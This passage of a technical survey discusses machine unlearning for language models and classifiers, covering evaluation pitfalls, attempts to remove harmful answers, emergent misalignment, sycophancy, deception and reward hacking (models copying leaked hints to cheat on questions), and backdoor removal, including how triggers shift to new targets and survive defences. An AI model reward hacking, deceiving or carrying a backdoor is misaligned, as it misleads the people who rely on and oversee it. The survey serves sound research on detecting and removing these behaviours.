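Dorna and colleagues argue that tuning on the forget set is acceptable in TOFU and MUSE because the task is to remove exactly those examples, so a developer may check them as often as she likes before release. This is reasonable, but it doesn't justify tuning on the questions that measure utility, which stand for everything else people might ask. The argument also doesn't apply to WMDP, where the test questions are supposed to show whether forgetting extends beyond the documents used in training.

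Huu-Tien and colleagues searched 10 noise levels for the RMU family and 14 for the other methods, and reported the best performance. For the longer phrases, they chose the noise level separately for each phrase length. A developer can release only one model, with one noise level, and doesn't know what phrases its users will type. RNA's gains on the altered questions are often too large for selection to explain, but selection could easily account for differences of a point or two.

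The remedy is to split the retained test data in two, using one half to choose λ, the stopping point and any noise level, and the other to test the chosen model once. Competing methods should get the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing among those trials.

### The minimum evidence for a claim of little side effect

A claim that unlearning had little side effect needs at least the following measurements, all from the same saved model.

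1. Forgetting, on examples outside the forget set as well as inside it, with a measure that can tell models with the knowledge from models without it. In one Zephyr run, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised accuracy on the altered questions to 58.7%. But the WMDP score was 51.9%, so the model had hardly forgotten anything.
2. Clean accuracy before and after, in percentage points, with the score expected from guessing and an estimate of uncertainty. If unlearning makes the news classifier wrong on 20 articles it used to get right, and right on 10 it used to get wrong, clean accuracy on 1,000 articles falls by one point. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten.
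3. Broad ability on data unrelated to the retain set, with a separate score for each test and the worst loss next to the average.
4. Accuracy on subjects close to the forget set or, for a backdoor, on clean inputs that resemble the trigger.
5. Accuracy on harmless inputs with and without words from the forget set. For a backdoor, triggered accuracy does this job.
6. For a model that writes, fluency on both forgotten and retained subjects, multi-step reasoning, instruction following, and the share of harmless requests it refuses.
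7. The same tests on a comparison model. A retrained model is best. If that is too expensive, a copy trained for the same number of steps on the retain set alone shows how much of the change comes from the extra training rather than from forgetting.
8. The number of settings tried, the rule for choosing between them, and final scores on data that played no part in the choice.

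## Which unwanted behaviours of language models have been unlearned, and how well?

Most unwanted behaviours of language models have no sharp boundary, unlike the backdoor in the news classifier, where an article either contains the rare word or doesn't. Nobody can list every harmful answer a chatbot might give, so a developer collects samples and hopes the model will lose the general tendency behind them.

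Unlearning a behaviour from samples can go wrong in two ways. The model may unlearn only the samples and keep the general behaviour, so that it avoids one set of insults but still insults people in other words. Or it may lose a useful skill close to the behaviour. For example, a model that has unlearned advice on poisoning people may no longer warn users which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

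### Building a forget set from samples

Samples usually come from user reports of bad answers or from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke such answers. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) point out that the samples don't have to come from the model's training data, or even from the model itself, because they stand for a general concept. Yao and colleagues apply the forget loss only to the answer, which they found much more effective than applying it to the question as well.

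The retain set should have the same format as the forget set. If the forget set contains questions and answers but the retain set contains passages from books, the model can learn to produce nonsense whenever it sees a question. Yao and colleagues found that models do this, so they used questions and answers for both sets.

A stricter design pairs good and bad answers to the same question. *RepSelect* (2026) does this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse whatever they believe. Its forget set has 250 sycophantic answers, and its retain set has impartial answers to the same prompts. The two sets differ only in the behaviour, so the retain loss protects the model's ability to discuss these subjects without protecting the flattery. *RepSelect* then measures the probability that the model assigns to sycophantic answers on 200 other prompts. However, these answers are long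 (a median of about 296 tokens), and a model could assign a low probability to these particular answers and still flatter users in its own words.

Choosing a forget set can be hard even when the target is a specific text. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model reproducing a song or book when the person asking doesn't know which training documents contain it. When they chose the forget set knowing how they would test the model, unlearning suppressed the requested text almost completely. But the models also got worse on songs and books that nobody had asked to remove, and some lost general ability. A behaviour has no specific text, so the choice of samples probably matters even more.

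### Harmful answers

Yao and colleagues were among the first to apply unlearning to the behaviour of language models. They took their forget set from PKU-SafeRLHF, which pairs questions with harmful and harmless answers, and their retain set from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. They combined gradient ascent on the harmful answers with a KL penalty that kept predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. A second version also trained the model to answer harmful questions with random, unrelated answers, and a third used the fixed reply "I can't assist it" instead.

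They compared these methods with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains the language model to score highly on it. The table gives the results for OPT-1.3B, a small language model. Variety is the share of distinct tokens in the answers to unseen harmful questions. The last column is a reward model's score for answers to ordinary questions, where higher is better.

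| Method | Harmful answers, forget set | Harmful answers, unseen questions | Variety | Quality on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 34% | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent + random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Gradient ascent + fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

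Yao and colleagues conclude that unlearning can align a model better than RLHF in 2% of the computing time, without any examples of good answers. The time saving is real, but the evidence for better alignment is weaker. Plain gradient ascent had the lowest rate of harmful answers partly because it made the model output mostly whitespace or nonsense, which the harmfulness classifier counts as harmless. Unlearning with random answers differed from RLHF by only one answer in 200 on the unseen questions, and RLHF did better on the forget set. Unlearning with a fixed refusal gave the best balance, but it specifies what the model should say, so it is partly refusal training.

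The random answers also worked less well on larger models. With Llama 2, the share of harmful answers to unseen questions fell from 51.5% to 3%, but variety fell from 0.36 to 0.17, and more than 80% of the text was a single repeated character.

Yao and colleagues defend blank answers as a stopgap, arguing that a single harmful answer can destroy a user's trust, so a developer with few resources should stop the harm first and worry about helpfulness later. This is reasonable in an emergency, but a filter that replaces the whole answer with a blank line would do the same without changing the model.

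Their early experiments, run before they added the KL penalty, also show that a model can unlearn specific harmful answers without unlearning the harmful behaviour. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, the loss on the harmful samples had passed 60, so the model was extremely unlikely to give those answers, but it still gave other harmful answers to the same questions. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it answered with whitespace, and by then it also answered harmless questions with nonsense.

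#### Do the effects carry over to unseen requests?

The results for seen and unseen questions are close in all these experiments, which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behaviour. But the unseen questions came from the test split of the same dataset, so they had the same style and covered similar subjects. The classifier that judged the answers was also trained on that dataset.

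A model that gives no useful answer to anything resembling a PKU-SafeRLHF question would get the same score. The ordinary questions wouldn't reveal this, because they came from TruthfulQA and look quite different. A better test would use harmful requests from another source, together with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. It would show whether the model still tends to answer harmful requests and whether it has lost the ability to answer harmless ones.

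#### Some bad answers are not worth unlearning

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, asked which bad answers a model should unlearn. Write J for the model's expected reward, a measure of how good its answers are, and θ₀ for its original weights. They unlearn a bad answer by minimising

$$\omega\,\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

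where L_f is the log-probability of the answer, ω is the weight on that example, and the second term keeps the model close to θ₀. Setting the gradient to zero gives a change in the weights of about −(ω/2λ)∇L_f, so the reward changes by about

$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2\lambda}\,\nabla J\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_f$$

Feng and colleagues omit λ from this formula, which is correct when λ = 1. If the inner product is positive, making the bad answer less likely also lowers the reward. This is gradient conflict again, with the reward in place of the retain loss. It can happen when a bad answer is fluent and well organised, because the model then also unlearns some of the qualities that answer shares with good ones.

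In tests on Llama 2 with 150 random groups of 32 bad answers, unlearning some groups raised the reward and unlearning others lowered it. In later tests, most of the possible gain came from a small number of examples. The U2A method therefore gives more weight to the examples whose unlearning should raise the reward most and leaves out the rest.

Plain gradient ascent reduced the success rate of harmful requests to Llama 2 only from 83.7% to 79.2% on one measure, while U2A reduced it to 11.2%. On another measure, U2A reduced the rate only from 93.3% to 74.6%, and perplexity rose from 8.5 to 11.0. Gradient ascent had a much larger effect in Yao and colleagues' experiments, probably because they continued for three to five times as many batches after the loss had shot up, whereas Feng and colleagues penalised any movement away from the original weights.

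They also compared U2A with DPO and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. DPO and PPO used 12,227 pairs of good and bad answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset about helpfulness, while U2A used only bad answers. Each cell in the table gives two win rates for the model's answers, the first adjusted for length and the second judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Original | PPO | DPO | Gradient ascent with U2A |
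|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.9% / 7.0% | 17.1% / 10.3% | 16.6% / 10.8% | 20.1% / 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% / 5.9% | 23.4% / 19.4% | 25.3% / 19.1% | 24.8% / 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0% / 4.9% | 14.7% / 10.5% | 14.5% / 10.7% | 15.0% / 9.6% |

Unlearning roughly matched preference training here, but with NPO as the forget loss it had lower win rates than DPO on every model. U2A also had no clear advantage in preventing harmful answers with Llama 2. Feng and colleagues explain that a model also needs to learn what to say, and adding good answers to U2A's training improved its results further. U2A isn't guided by bad answers alone, because it uses a reward to choose between them, and a developer who has a reward model has already done part of RLHF.

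### Toxic language and social bias

In the best-known early result on toxic language, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task vector from GPT-2 Large, which made its toxic outputs much rarer and barely changed its perplexity. The forget set was large and consistent, and the behaviour was a broad style of writing, which may be why a single direction in the weights captured so much of it. But neither the rate of toxic outputs nor the perplexity showed whether the model could still recognise or discuss an insult, as a model that helps moderators would need to.

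Researchers later applied the same subtraction to harmful answers. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses it as a baseline, alongside gradient ascent and ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. The fine-tuning is meant to overwrite the harmful answers.

Unlearning can replace a model's abusive replies with equally useless ones. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) shows replies to a hostile prompt that contains a swear word. The original model responded with more abuse. After unlearning with a method called WAGLE, the model offered to change the subject and kept repeating the offer until its text was no longer grammatical. This is one chosen example, but the reply would probably count as a complete success if judged only by a toxicity score.

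Social bias is harder to put into a forget set, because it often appears only when many answers are compared. Suppose a model writes stories in which nurses are nearly always women and engineers nearly always men. Each story is acceptable on its own, and gradient ascent on the stories about female nurses would make the model worse at writing about women or nurses. A better forget set would contain explicit stereotypes, or pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, with a loss that penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two prompts. Researchers have also applied task vectors to social bias.

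Unlearning can also weaken a model's existing protection against bias. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) found that models that unlearned refusals in one area also refused less in others, including bias. Adding retain data from those other areas restored many but not all of the refusals. An audit of a narrow change should therefore cover safety behaviours that seem unrelated to it.

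### False statements

Unlearning a false answer doesn't teach the model the true one. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, gradient ascent makes "Sydney" less likely, but the probability may pass to "Melbourne" instead of "Canberra". Similarly, after a backdoor is unlearned, the model can assign inputs containing the trigger to another wrong class.

Yao and colleagues tried to avoid this by teaching the model to give no answer. Their forget set contained false answers to deliberately misleading questions from the HaluEval dataset, and the retain set was again TruthfulQA, whose questions they describe as straightforward. On unseen misleading questions, gradient ascent reduced the rate of false answers from 45.5% to 8.5% with Llama 2 and from 60% to 9% with OPT-1.3B. Reward scores for answers to ordinary questions stayed about the same or rose.

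The models did this by no longer giving meaningful answers to the misleading questions. The variety of Llama 2's responses to them fell from 0.47 to 0.01, which means it repeated the same token. The test counted a response as false only if it was clearly more similar to the known false answer than to the true one, so it usually didn't count a string of identical characters as false. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the two datasets contain different kinds of questions, and that the model only has to learn which kind to leave unanswered. This doesn't make the model more truthful, though it might be useful if users asked misleading questions in the style of HaluEval.

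Shankar and colleagues consider unlearning poorly suited to removing false statements because they attribute these statements to tangled associations among the facts a model has learned. Suppressing one false output leaves those associations in place. A developer would have to weaken the associations without damaging the true facts that depend on them.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models to write insecure code. A model trained this way may suggest expired medication to a bored user.

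He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, reproduced this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. After they trained it on insecure code, another language model classified 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended prompts as misaligned. The behaviour has no trigger, so they couldn't build a targeted training set. They instead used 500 general safety examples written by Claude Opus, which worked better than the same number from two established preference datasets.

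Supervised fine-tuning on these examples, a form of replacement training, reduced misaligned answers to 3.8%. This is better evidence of carry-over than the harmful-answer experiments, because the examples were not selected to match the test prompts. However, the size of the improvement depends on the judge. With three other judges, the rate after fine-tuning was 3.8%, 8.3% and 12.1%.

He and colleagues also tested two kinds of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model towards those that score above the group's average. Their own method, PEARL, adds a harder task. It cuts off a misaligned answer from the original misaligned model at a random point and rewards the model being trained for continuing it well. This trains the model to recover from bad starts, which it would rarely encounter once most of its answers were good.

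After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, PEARL reduced misalignment to 1.0% and GRPO reduced it to 3.2%. Without the fine-tuning, PEARL reduced it to 0.1% and GRPO to 0.3%, so GRPO on its own came close to PEARL in immediate effect. Misalignment after PEARL was 0.5% or lower as measured by each of the other three judges. The model scored 53.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after PEARL, down from 55.2% before any of this training.

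He and colleagues used the insecure code, the obvious forget set, for their gradient ascent baseline. But the code may only activate a disposition that the model already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a few directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Removing them from the weight gradients instead had almost no effect. If this holds for other models, a developer could make a model unlearn the code completely and still leave the disposition in place.

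Some evidence suggests that a model's disposition to misbehave can survive after its behaviour improves. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked internal features linked to misalignment, including one it calls the "toxic persona". When a model misaligned by training on insecure code was retrained on correct health advice, this feature became less active but didn't return to its original level.

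Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier can often prevent it and make unlearning unnecessary. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. Much of the apparently rapid realignment disappeared once they controlled for response length in the training data. Researchers who report a cure should therefore check that the new data didn't just change the length of the model's answers.

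### Sycophancy, deception and reward hacking

Evidence on unlearning these three behaviours is still limited. RepSelect's paired forget set offers a sound way to study sycophancy, and *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) studies deception. Deception is especially difficult to sample because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model represents as true. A forget set of false answers could therefore train the model to avoid errors without changing its tendency to deceive.

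In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. He and colleagues studied a simple related behaviour, in which a model copies an answer leaked in the prompt instead of solving the problem. They trained models to follow hints that pointed to a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. Some hints looked like the code of an automatic grader, and others claimed that a senior researcher had confirmed the answer. The hint acts as a trigger, but even before this training, the models followed hints on 20% to 26% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

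Each method received the same number of prompts and training updates. Gradient ascent raised the loss on hint-following answers and lowered it on normal answers to questions without hints. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the true answer. In the table, cheating is how often the model switches to the suggested wrong answer when a hint is added to a question it answers correctly without one.

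| Method | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy without hint / with hint / cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy without hint / with hint / cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% / 43.0% / 26.1% | 53.8% / 42.9% / 19.8% |
| Trained to cheat | 45.5% / 14.0% / 70.3% | 46.8% / 9.7% / 71.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% / 31.8% / 44.7% | 39.5% / 0.7% / 0.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.2% / 51.1% / 5.9% | 47.4% / 45.6% / 3.9% |
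| GRPO | 56.1% / 50.8% / 6.6% | 25.1% / 1.3% / 74.8% |
| PEARL | 58.7% / 55.4% / 2.0% | 49.7% / 48.1% / 1.6% |

Gradient ascent gave the lowest cheating rate on Qwen3-4B, but the resulting model answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly, far worse than guessing. It stopped giving the suggested answers and did not go back to solving the problems. On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent preserved accuracy on ordinary questions but left well over half of the cheating.

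GRPO failed on the smaller model for a different reason. Almost every answer the model sampled was a cheating one, so the answers within a group hardly differed and GRPO had little to learn from. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO fixed this and reduced cheating to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints was still only 40.8%.

Supervised fine-tuning clearly beat gradient ascent in this comparison, except on the cheating rate for Qwen3-4B, which is misleading. Both methods had the same training budget, but for questions with hints, fine-tuning had the correct answers, while gradient ascent had only examples of cheating to train against. Developers who can get correct answers this easily have little reason not to use them.

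## How well does unlearning remove a backdoor when the trigger is known?

A developer who knows the trigger can insert it into any article to build a large, accurate forget set, which is hard to assemble for flattery or false statements. Knowing the trigger, researchers have often reduced a backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to a few per cent while losing less than four percentage points of clean accuracy. But a low success rate can be misleading, because the trigger may still control the classifier's answer.

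### Gradient ascent on poisoned examples

Further training on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place because no clean example contains the trigger, so the loss barely depends on how the model responds to it. Researchers therefore turned to gradient ascent on the poisoned examples.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, applied ascent while an image classifier was still in training. They noticed that a classifier learns poisoned pictures much faster than clean ones, because a fixed trigger is easier to learn than the appearance of a dog. In the first 20 of 100 epochs, whenever the loss on a picture fell below 0.5, their method switched to ascent on that picture and pushed the loss back up. This kept most clean pictures near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned ones still dropped below it. They then set aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. For the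 other 80 epochs, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{other }99\%}\left[\ell\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated }1\%}\left[\ell\right]$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy on one picture.

On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over ten attacks was 7.7% with unlearning, compared with 97.7% after ordinary training on the same poisoned data. Clean accuracy was 84.8% with unlearning and 83.6% after ordinary training. The most resistant attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time.

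The result is surprising because the attacker had poisoned 10% of the pictures, and about nine-tenths of those stayed in the 99%, where training on them continued to reinforce the backdoor. The formula helps explain why ascent had the stronger effect. It averages the two groups separately, so if all the isolated pictures are poisoned, they make up the entire ascent term, while the remaining poisoned pictures make up only 9% of the other term. Ascent outweighs them by 11 to 1. If half the data is poisoned, the ratio falls to 2 to 1, and at 70% it is only 1.4 to 1. ASR rose with the poisoning rate for an attack that blends a second image into the picture, from 16.2% at 10% poisoning to 27.3% at 50% and 62.3% at 70%. With a simple patch as the trigger, it stayed at about 5% even at 70% poisoning.

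For the patch trigger, Li and colleagues also tried other ways of using the isolated pictures, with 20% set aside instead of 1%. Discarding the isolated pictures and fine-tuning the whole network on the rest left ASR at 99.1%. Shuffling the isolated pictures' labels reduced it to 30.2%, and retraining from scratch without those pictures reduced it to 11.2%, compared with 3.0% for ascent.

### How the trigger shifts to another class

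Li and colleagues measured ASR and clean accuracy, but neither metric can show whether a trigger has gained a new target. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Shift the Trigger* that gradient ascent on text classifiers can cause this problem, which they named trigger shifting.

The shift follows from the derivative of cross-entropy, which makes ascent raise the logit z_k of every class except the target at a rate of p_k. Suppose that the four logits can move freely and that the steps are very small. If s measures how much ascent has taken place, then for every class except the target

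$$\frac{d}{ds}\,e^{-z_k} = -e^{-z_k}\,p_k = -\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The right-hand side is the same for all these classes, so e^{−z_k} falls equally fast for each. The class with the highest logit starts with the smallest e^{−z_k}, so that value reaches zero first. As it approaches zero, the class's logit grows without limit, while the other two logits stay finite. The runner-up therefore gains nearly all the probability that the target loses, even if its initial lead was small.

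The table follows one triggered article that the backdoored news classifier starts by calling Sports with 97% confidence.

| Stage of ascent | Sports | Business | World | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 97.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Sports at about half | 52.5% | 42.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Sports at about a fifth | 21.5% | 73.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Sports nearly gone | 1.1% | 97.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

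World and Sci/Tech gain a little probability at first and then lose it. Business starts out four times as probable as either and ends up about 150 times as probable.

This is harmless when the runner-up is the correct class, as it may well be for an article about interest rates. But a real network's logits share weights, and every example in the forget set contains the same trigger. Updates involving the trigger add up across the set, so the class that most often comes second can become associated with the trigger. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a competition among the remaining classes that ends with the trigger connected to one of them.

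If the model now classifies every triggered article in the balanced test set as Business, ASR is zero, but triggered accuracy is only 25%, the same as with a perfect backdoor to Sports. An attacker who discovers the change can control the classifier again, with Business as the new target.

With two classes, the trigger can shift only to the other class, and a common way of measuring ASR makes this look as if the backdoor has been removed. In *Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models*, Kazemi, Hussain and colleagues (2024) placed a fixed sentence at the start of 5% of the negative film reviews in a training set and labelled those reviews positive. Applying gradient ascent to the resulting BERT classifier, without a retain loss, reduced ASR from 100% to 1.9%. A model retrained on clean data had an ASR of 11.0%, presumably because it mistakes some negative reviews for positive ones whether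 or not they contain the sentence.

An ASR far below the retrained model's is a warning sign that the classifier either now treats the trigger sentence as evidence of a negative review or has become biased towards "negative" in general. Overall accuracy was 78.8%, against 88.7% for the retrained model, so at least some of the damage was general. Inserting the sentence into positive reviews would show how much of the effect depends on the trigger.

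Kazemi and colleagues also tested CodeBERT, a model that classifies program code as secure or insecure. The backdoor made it accept insecure code. Ascent reduced ASR to zero but left accuracy at 46.2%, worse than random guessing. A classifier that calls almost everything insecure would produce this pattern. When they stopped ascent at the point where the model gave the attacker's label for about half the poisoned examples, accuracy was 57.1%, but ASR was still 39.0%. Their own method, LyA, penalises changes to weights that matter for clean data. It raised BERT's accuracy by about three points at best and made almost no difference to CodeBERT at the end of training.

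### Robust Gradient Ascent

Suppose the trigger adds some amount to each class's logit, on top of what the article's words contribute. In the backdoored classifier it adds a large amount to Sports, whereas in a clean classifier it adds roughly nothing to any class. A better method has to bring the trigger's contributions back to roughly zero. Ascent reduces the Sports contribution towards zero, but nothing in the loss makes it stop there. If ascent continues, the trigger counts against Sports and in favour of Business.

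Zhao and colleagues designed Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA) to prevent this overshoot. Its loss combines a forget term, controlled by a dynamic penalty that weakens ascent as unlearning proceeds, with a retain term that preserves accuracy on clean text and a regulariser that keeps the weights close to those of a clean base model. Ascent is meant to fade before the trigger takes a new target, so that the retain term and the regulariser determine the rest of training. The trigger's contribution could still shift before then, because the penalty changes only the strength of ascent.

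Chapagain and colleagues compared RGA with their own method. With rare words as the trigger on AG News, RGA raised BERT's triggered accuracy to 88.3%, close to the retrained model's 89.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

RGA doesn't eliminate shifting in every case. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, Chapagain and colleagues used a fixed phrase to make BERT label negative reviews positive. After RGA, only 3.6% of negative reviews containing the phrase were labelled positive. But accuracy on all reviews with the phrase was 84.9%, and the test set has almost equal numbers of each class, so the classifier must have labelled about 27% of the positive reviews negative. The retrained model's accuracy with the phrase present was high enough that it can't have mislabelled more than about 21% of them, so RGA had evidently turned the phrase into weak evidence for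 "negative".

The same calculation shows a much larger shift under NPO, although its push also fades. For Llama 2 with an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, NPO reduced flips to the positive class to 6.0%, but triggered accuracy was only 66.9%. The unlearned model therefore labelled about 60% of the positive reviews with that structure as negative, compared with at most 42% for the retrained model. Triggered accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.9 points across the three runs, so the shift was probably much worse in some than in others.

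### Training the model to ignore the trigger

Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), the method of Chapagain and colleagues, contains no gradient ascent. It takes a clean article x, makes a copy x′ with the trigger inserted, and trains the classifier to treat the two alike. If p and q are the predictions for x and x′, h and h′ the corresponding internal activations, θ the current weights and θ₀ the backdoored model's weights, the loss is

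$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(p,y) + \lambda_1\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\right] + \lambda_2\left[1-\cos(h,h')\right] + \lambda_3\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

- The cross-entropy on the clean article, with its correct label y, preserves accuracy.
- The KL divergences, one in each direction, penalise any difference between the two predictions.
- The cosine term brings the internal activations into line.
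- The squared distance discourages large changes to the weights.

The clean articles' labels are essential. Without them, the classifier could make the two predictions equal by answering "Sports" to both.

Unlike ascent, the KL terms have a definite endpoint, p = q, and they penalise a shift to Business as well as the backdoor's original shift to Sports. By Pinsker's inequality, inserting the trigger can change any class's probability by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points.

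The limit applies only to pairs on which the divergence is that small. Training lowers an average over the available articles and triggers, and Chapagain and colleagues state that it gives no guarantee for other triggers. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers after several defences had suppressed the known trigger, and found that other patterns could still activate the backdoor more than 90% of the time.

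Chapagain and colleagues tested five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger, for a total of 45 settings. Their main measure is the absolute difference in triggered accuracy between the unlearned model and a retrained one. TICU used the same three values of λ throughout and had the smallest difference in 30 of the 45 settings. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 points on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) or Qwen2.

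The table gives triggered accuracy in five of the settings. HSOL is a set of social media posts for detecting hate speech, and "syntax" means the trigger is an unusual sentence structure. The rival in each row is the strongest other unlearning method for that setting.

| Model, data and trigger | Backdoored | Best rival | TICU | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News, rare words | 25.1% | 88.3% (RGA) | 90.4% | 89.6% |
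| Llama 2, SST-2, syntax | 53.2% | 66.9% (NPO) | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 2, HSOL, syntax | 50.3% | 72.4% (RGA) | 70.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2, AG News, syntax | 25.4% | 78.1% (RGA) | 75.6% | 80.9% |
| Mistral, AG News, syntax | 25.2% | 45.9% (RGA) | 46.8% | 78.5% |

The main measure is slightly unfair to TICU because it counts a score above the retrained model's as an error. In five of the 15 settings that TICU lost, its triggered accuracy was higher than both the rival's and the retrained model's. On triggered accuracy alone, TICU beat the listed rival in 35 settings.

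TICU does much worse on flips to the attacker's target. It had a lower flip rate than the rival in only 17 of the 45 settings, or 18 if one entry is a misprint. That entry gives a flip rate of 60.3% and a triggered accuracy of 95.3%, which is impossible with two classes of equal size. The theory partly predicts TICU's weaker result, since ascent keeps pushing the target class down even after the trigger has become neutral.

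Unlearning failed most clearly for Mistral on AG News with the syntactic trigger, where triggered accuracy stayed 31.7 points below the retrained model's. The flip rate was 69.1%. If every flip went to the target class, as the definition requires, flips account for nearly all the errors. The backdoor had therefore largely survived, with little sign that errors had shifted to other classes.

TICU removed the same kind of backdoor from BERT and Llama 2 almost completely, so the trigger alone can't explain the failure on Mistral. A more likely cause is how Chapagain and colleagues obtained the trigger. They used CUBE, which looks for small, dense clusters of similar examples, to find suspicious articles, and then estimated the trigger from those. If CUBE missed many of the rewritten articles for Mistral, RGA and TICU would both have worked from poor information, which could explain why both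 failed. However, the researchers didn't measure how accurately CUBE found poisoned articles or repeat the tests with the true trigger, so this remains a guess. The results may understate how well TICU works when the developer knows the true trigger.

Removing the squared-distance term from the loss raised the flip rate for Qwen2 on AG News with rare words from 9.3% to 40.9%. This is surprising because the term pulls the weights towards the backdoored model, which might be expected to make the backdoor harder to remove. Chapagain and colleagues attribute the term's benefit to more stable training, but they don't test that explanation separately.

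Their comparison also leaves out ordinary training on triggered articles with their correct labels, which requires only what TICU already uses. TICU's extra terms are worthwhile only if they do better than this simpler method.

### Subtracting the backdoor from CLIP

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove backdoors by subtracting a task vector, a method they call TBAR (trigger removal by backdoor arithmetic). They fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on triggered pictures with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor. They then subtract the resulting change in weights from the backdoored model, scaled by a factor α chosen on a validation set.

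TBAR depends on weight disentanglement, the hypothesis that one direction in the weights governs behaviour on triggered pictures and another governs behaviour on clean ones. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested it by splitting the total change from fine-tuning into a trigger part and a remainder. Over a wide range of scales, adding one part hardly affected predictions that belonged to the other. Because they defined the clean direction as what remained after subtracting the trigger part, the test confirms that the subtraction worked but doesn't show that clean knowledge has a direction of its own.

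The main TBAR experiments used CLIP image encoders fine-tuned on datasets with 3% of the pictures poisoned, and a forget set of 2,000 triggered pictures. On SUN397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, a square patch trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.4%. TBAR reduced this to 1.25% and lowered clean accuracy from 74.4% to 70.7%. When the trigger was faint noise or slight warping, ASR fell from over 99% to zero and clean accuracy fell by about 1.4 points. Across all datasets and triggers, the model retained about 96% of its clean accuracy on average.

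That percentage includes ability that CLIP had before fine-tuning. The original CLIP scored 61.5% on SUN397, and fine-tuning added 13.0 points. Removing the patch backdoor then lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, more than a quarter of that gain. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, or 44% of the 7.7 points gained from fine-tuning.

A trigger vector can also transfer between models. Abdelraheem and colleagues extracted vectors from a backdoored ImageNet model and subtracted them from models trained on other data with the same triggers. With the patch trigger on SUN397, ASR fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, even though the patch led to a different target class there. The vector apparently captured something more general than the link between a patch and one label. The loss of accuracy varied. With the noise trigger, SUN397 accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.9%.

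#### How subtraction differs from ascent

Over a single small step, TBAR and gradient ascent are the same method. One step of ordinary training on the triggered pictures changes the weights by −η∇L, and subtracting that change with scale α gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} + \alpha\,\eta\,\nabla L$$

which is one step of ascent with learning rate αη. The two methods diverge over many steps. TBAR computes its gradients while the backdoor is getting stronger, so they tend to shrink, and then moves the weights along one fixed line. Ascent computes a new gradient after every step, and these gradients grow as the backdoor disappears.

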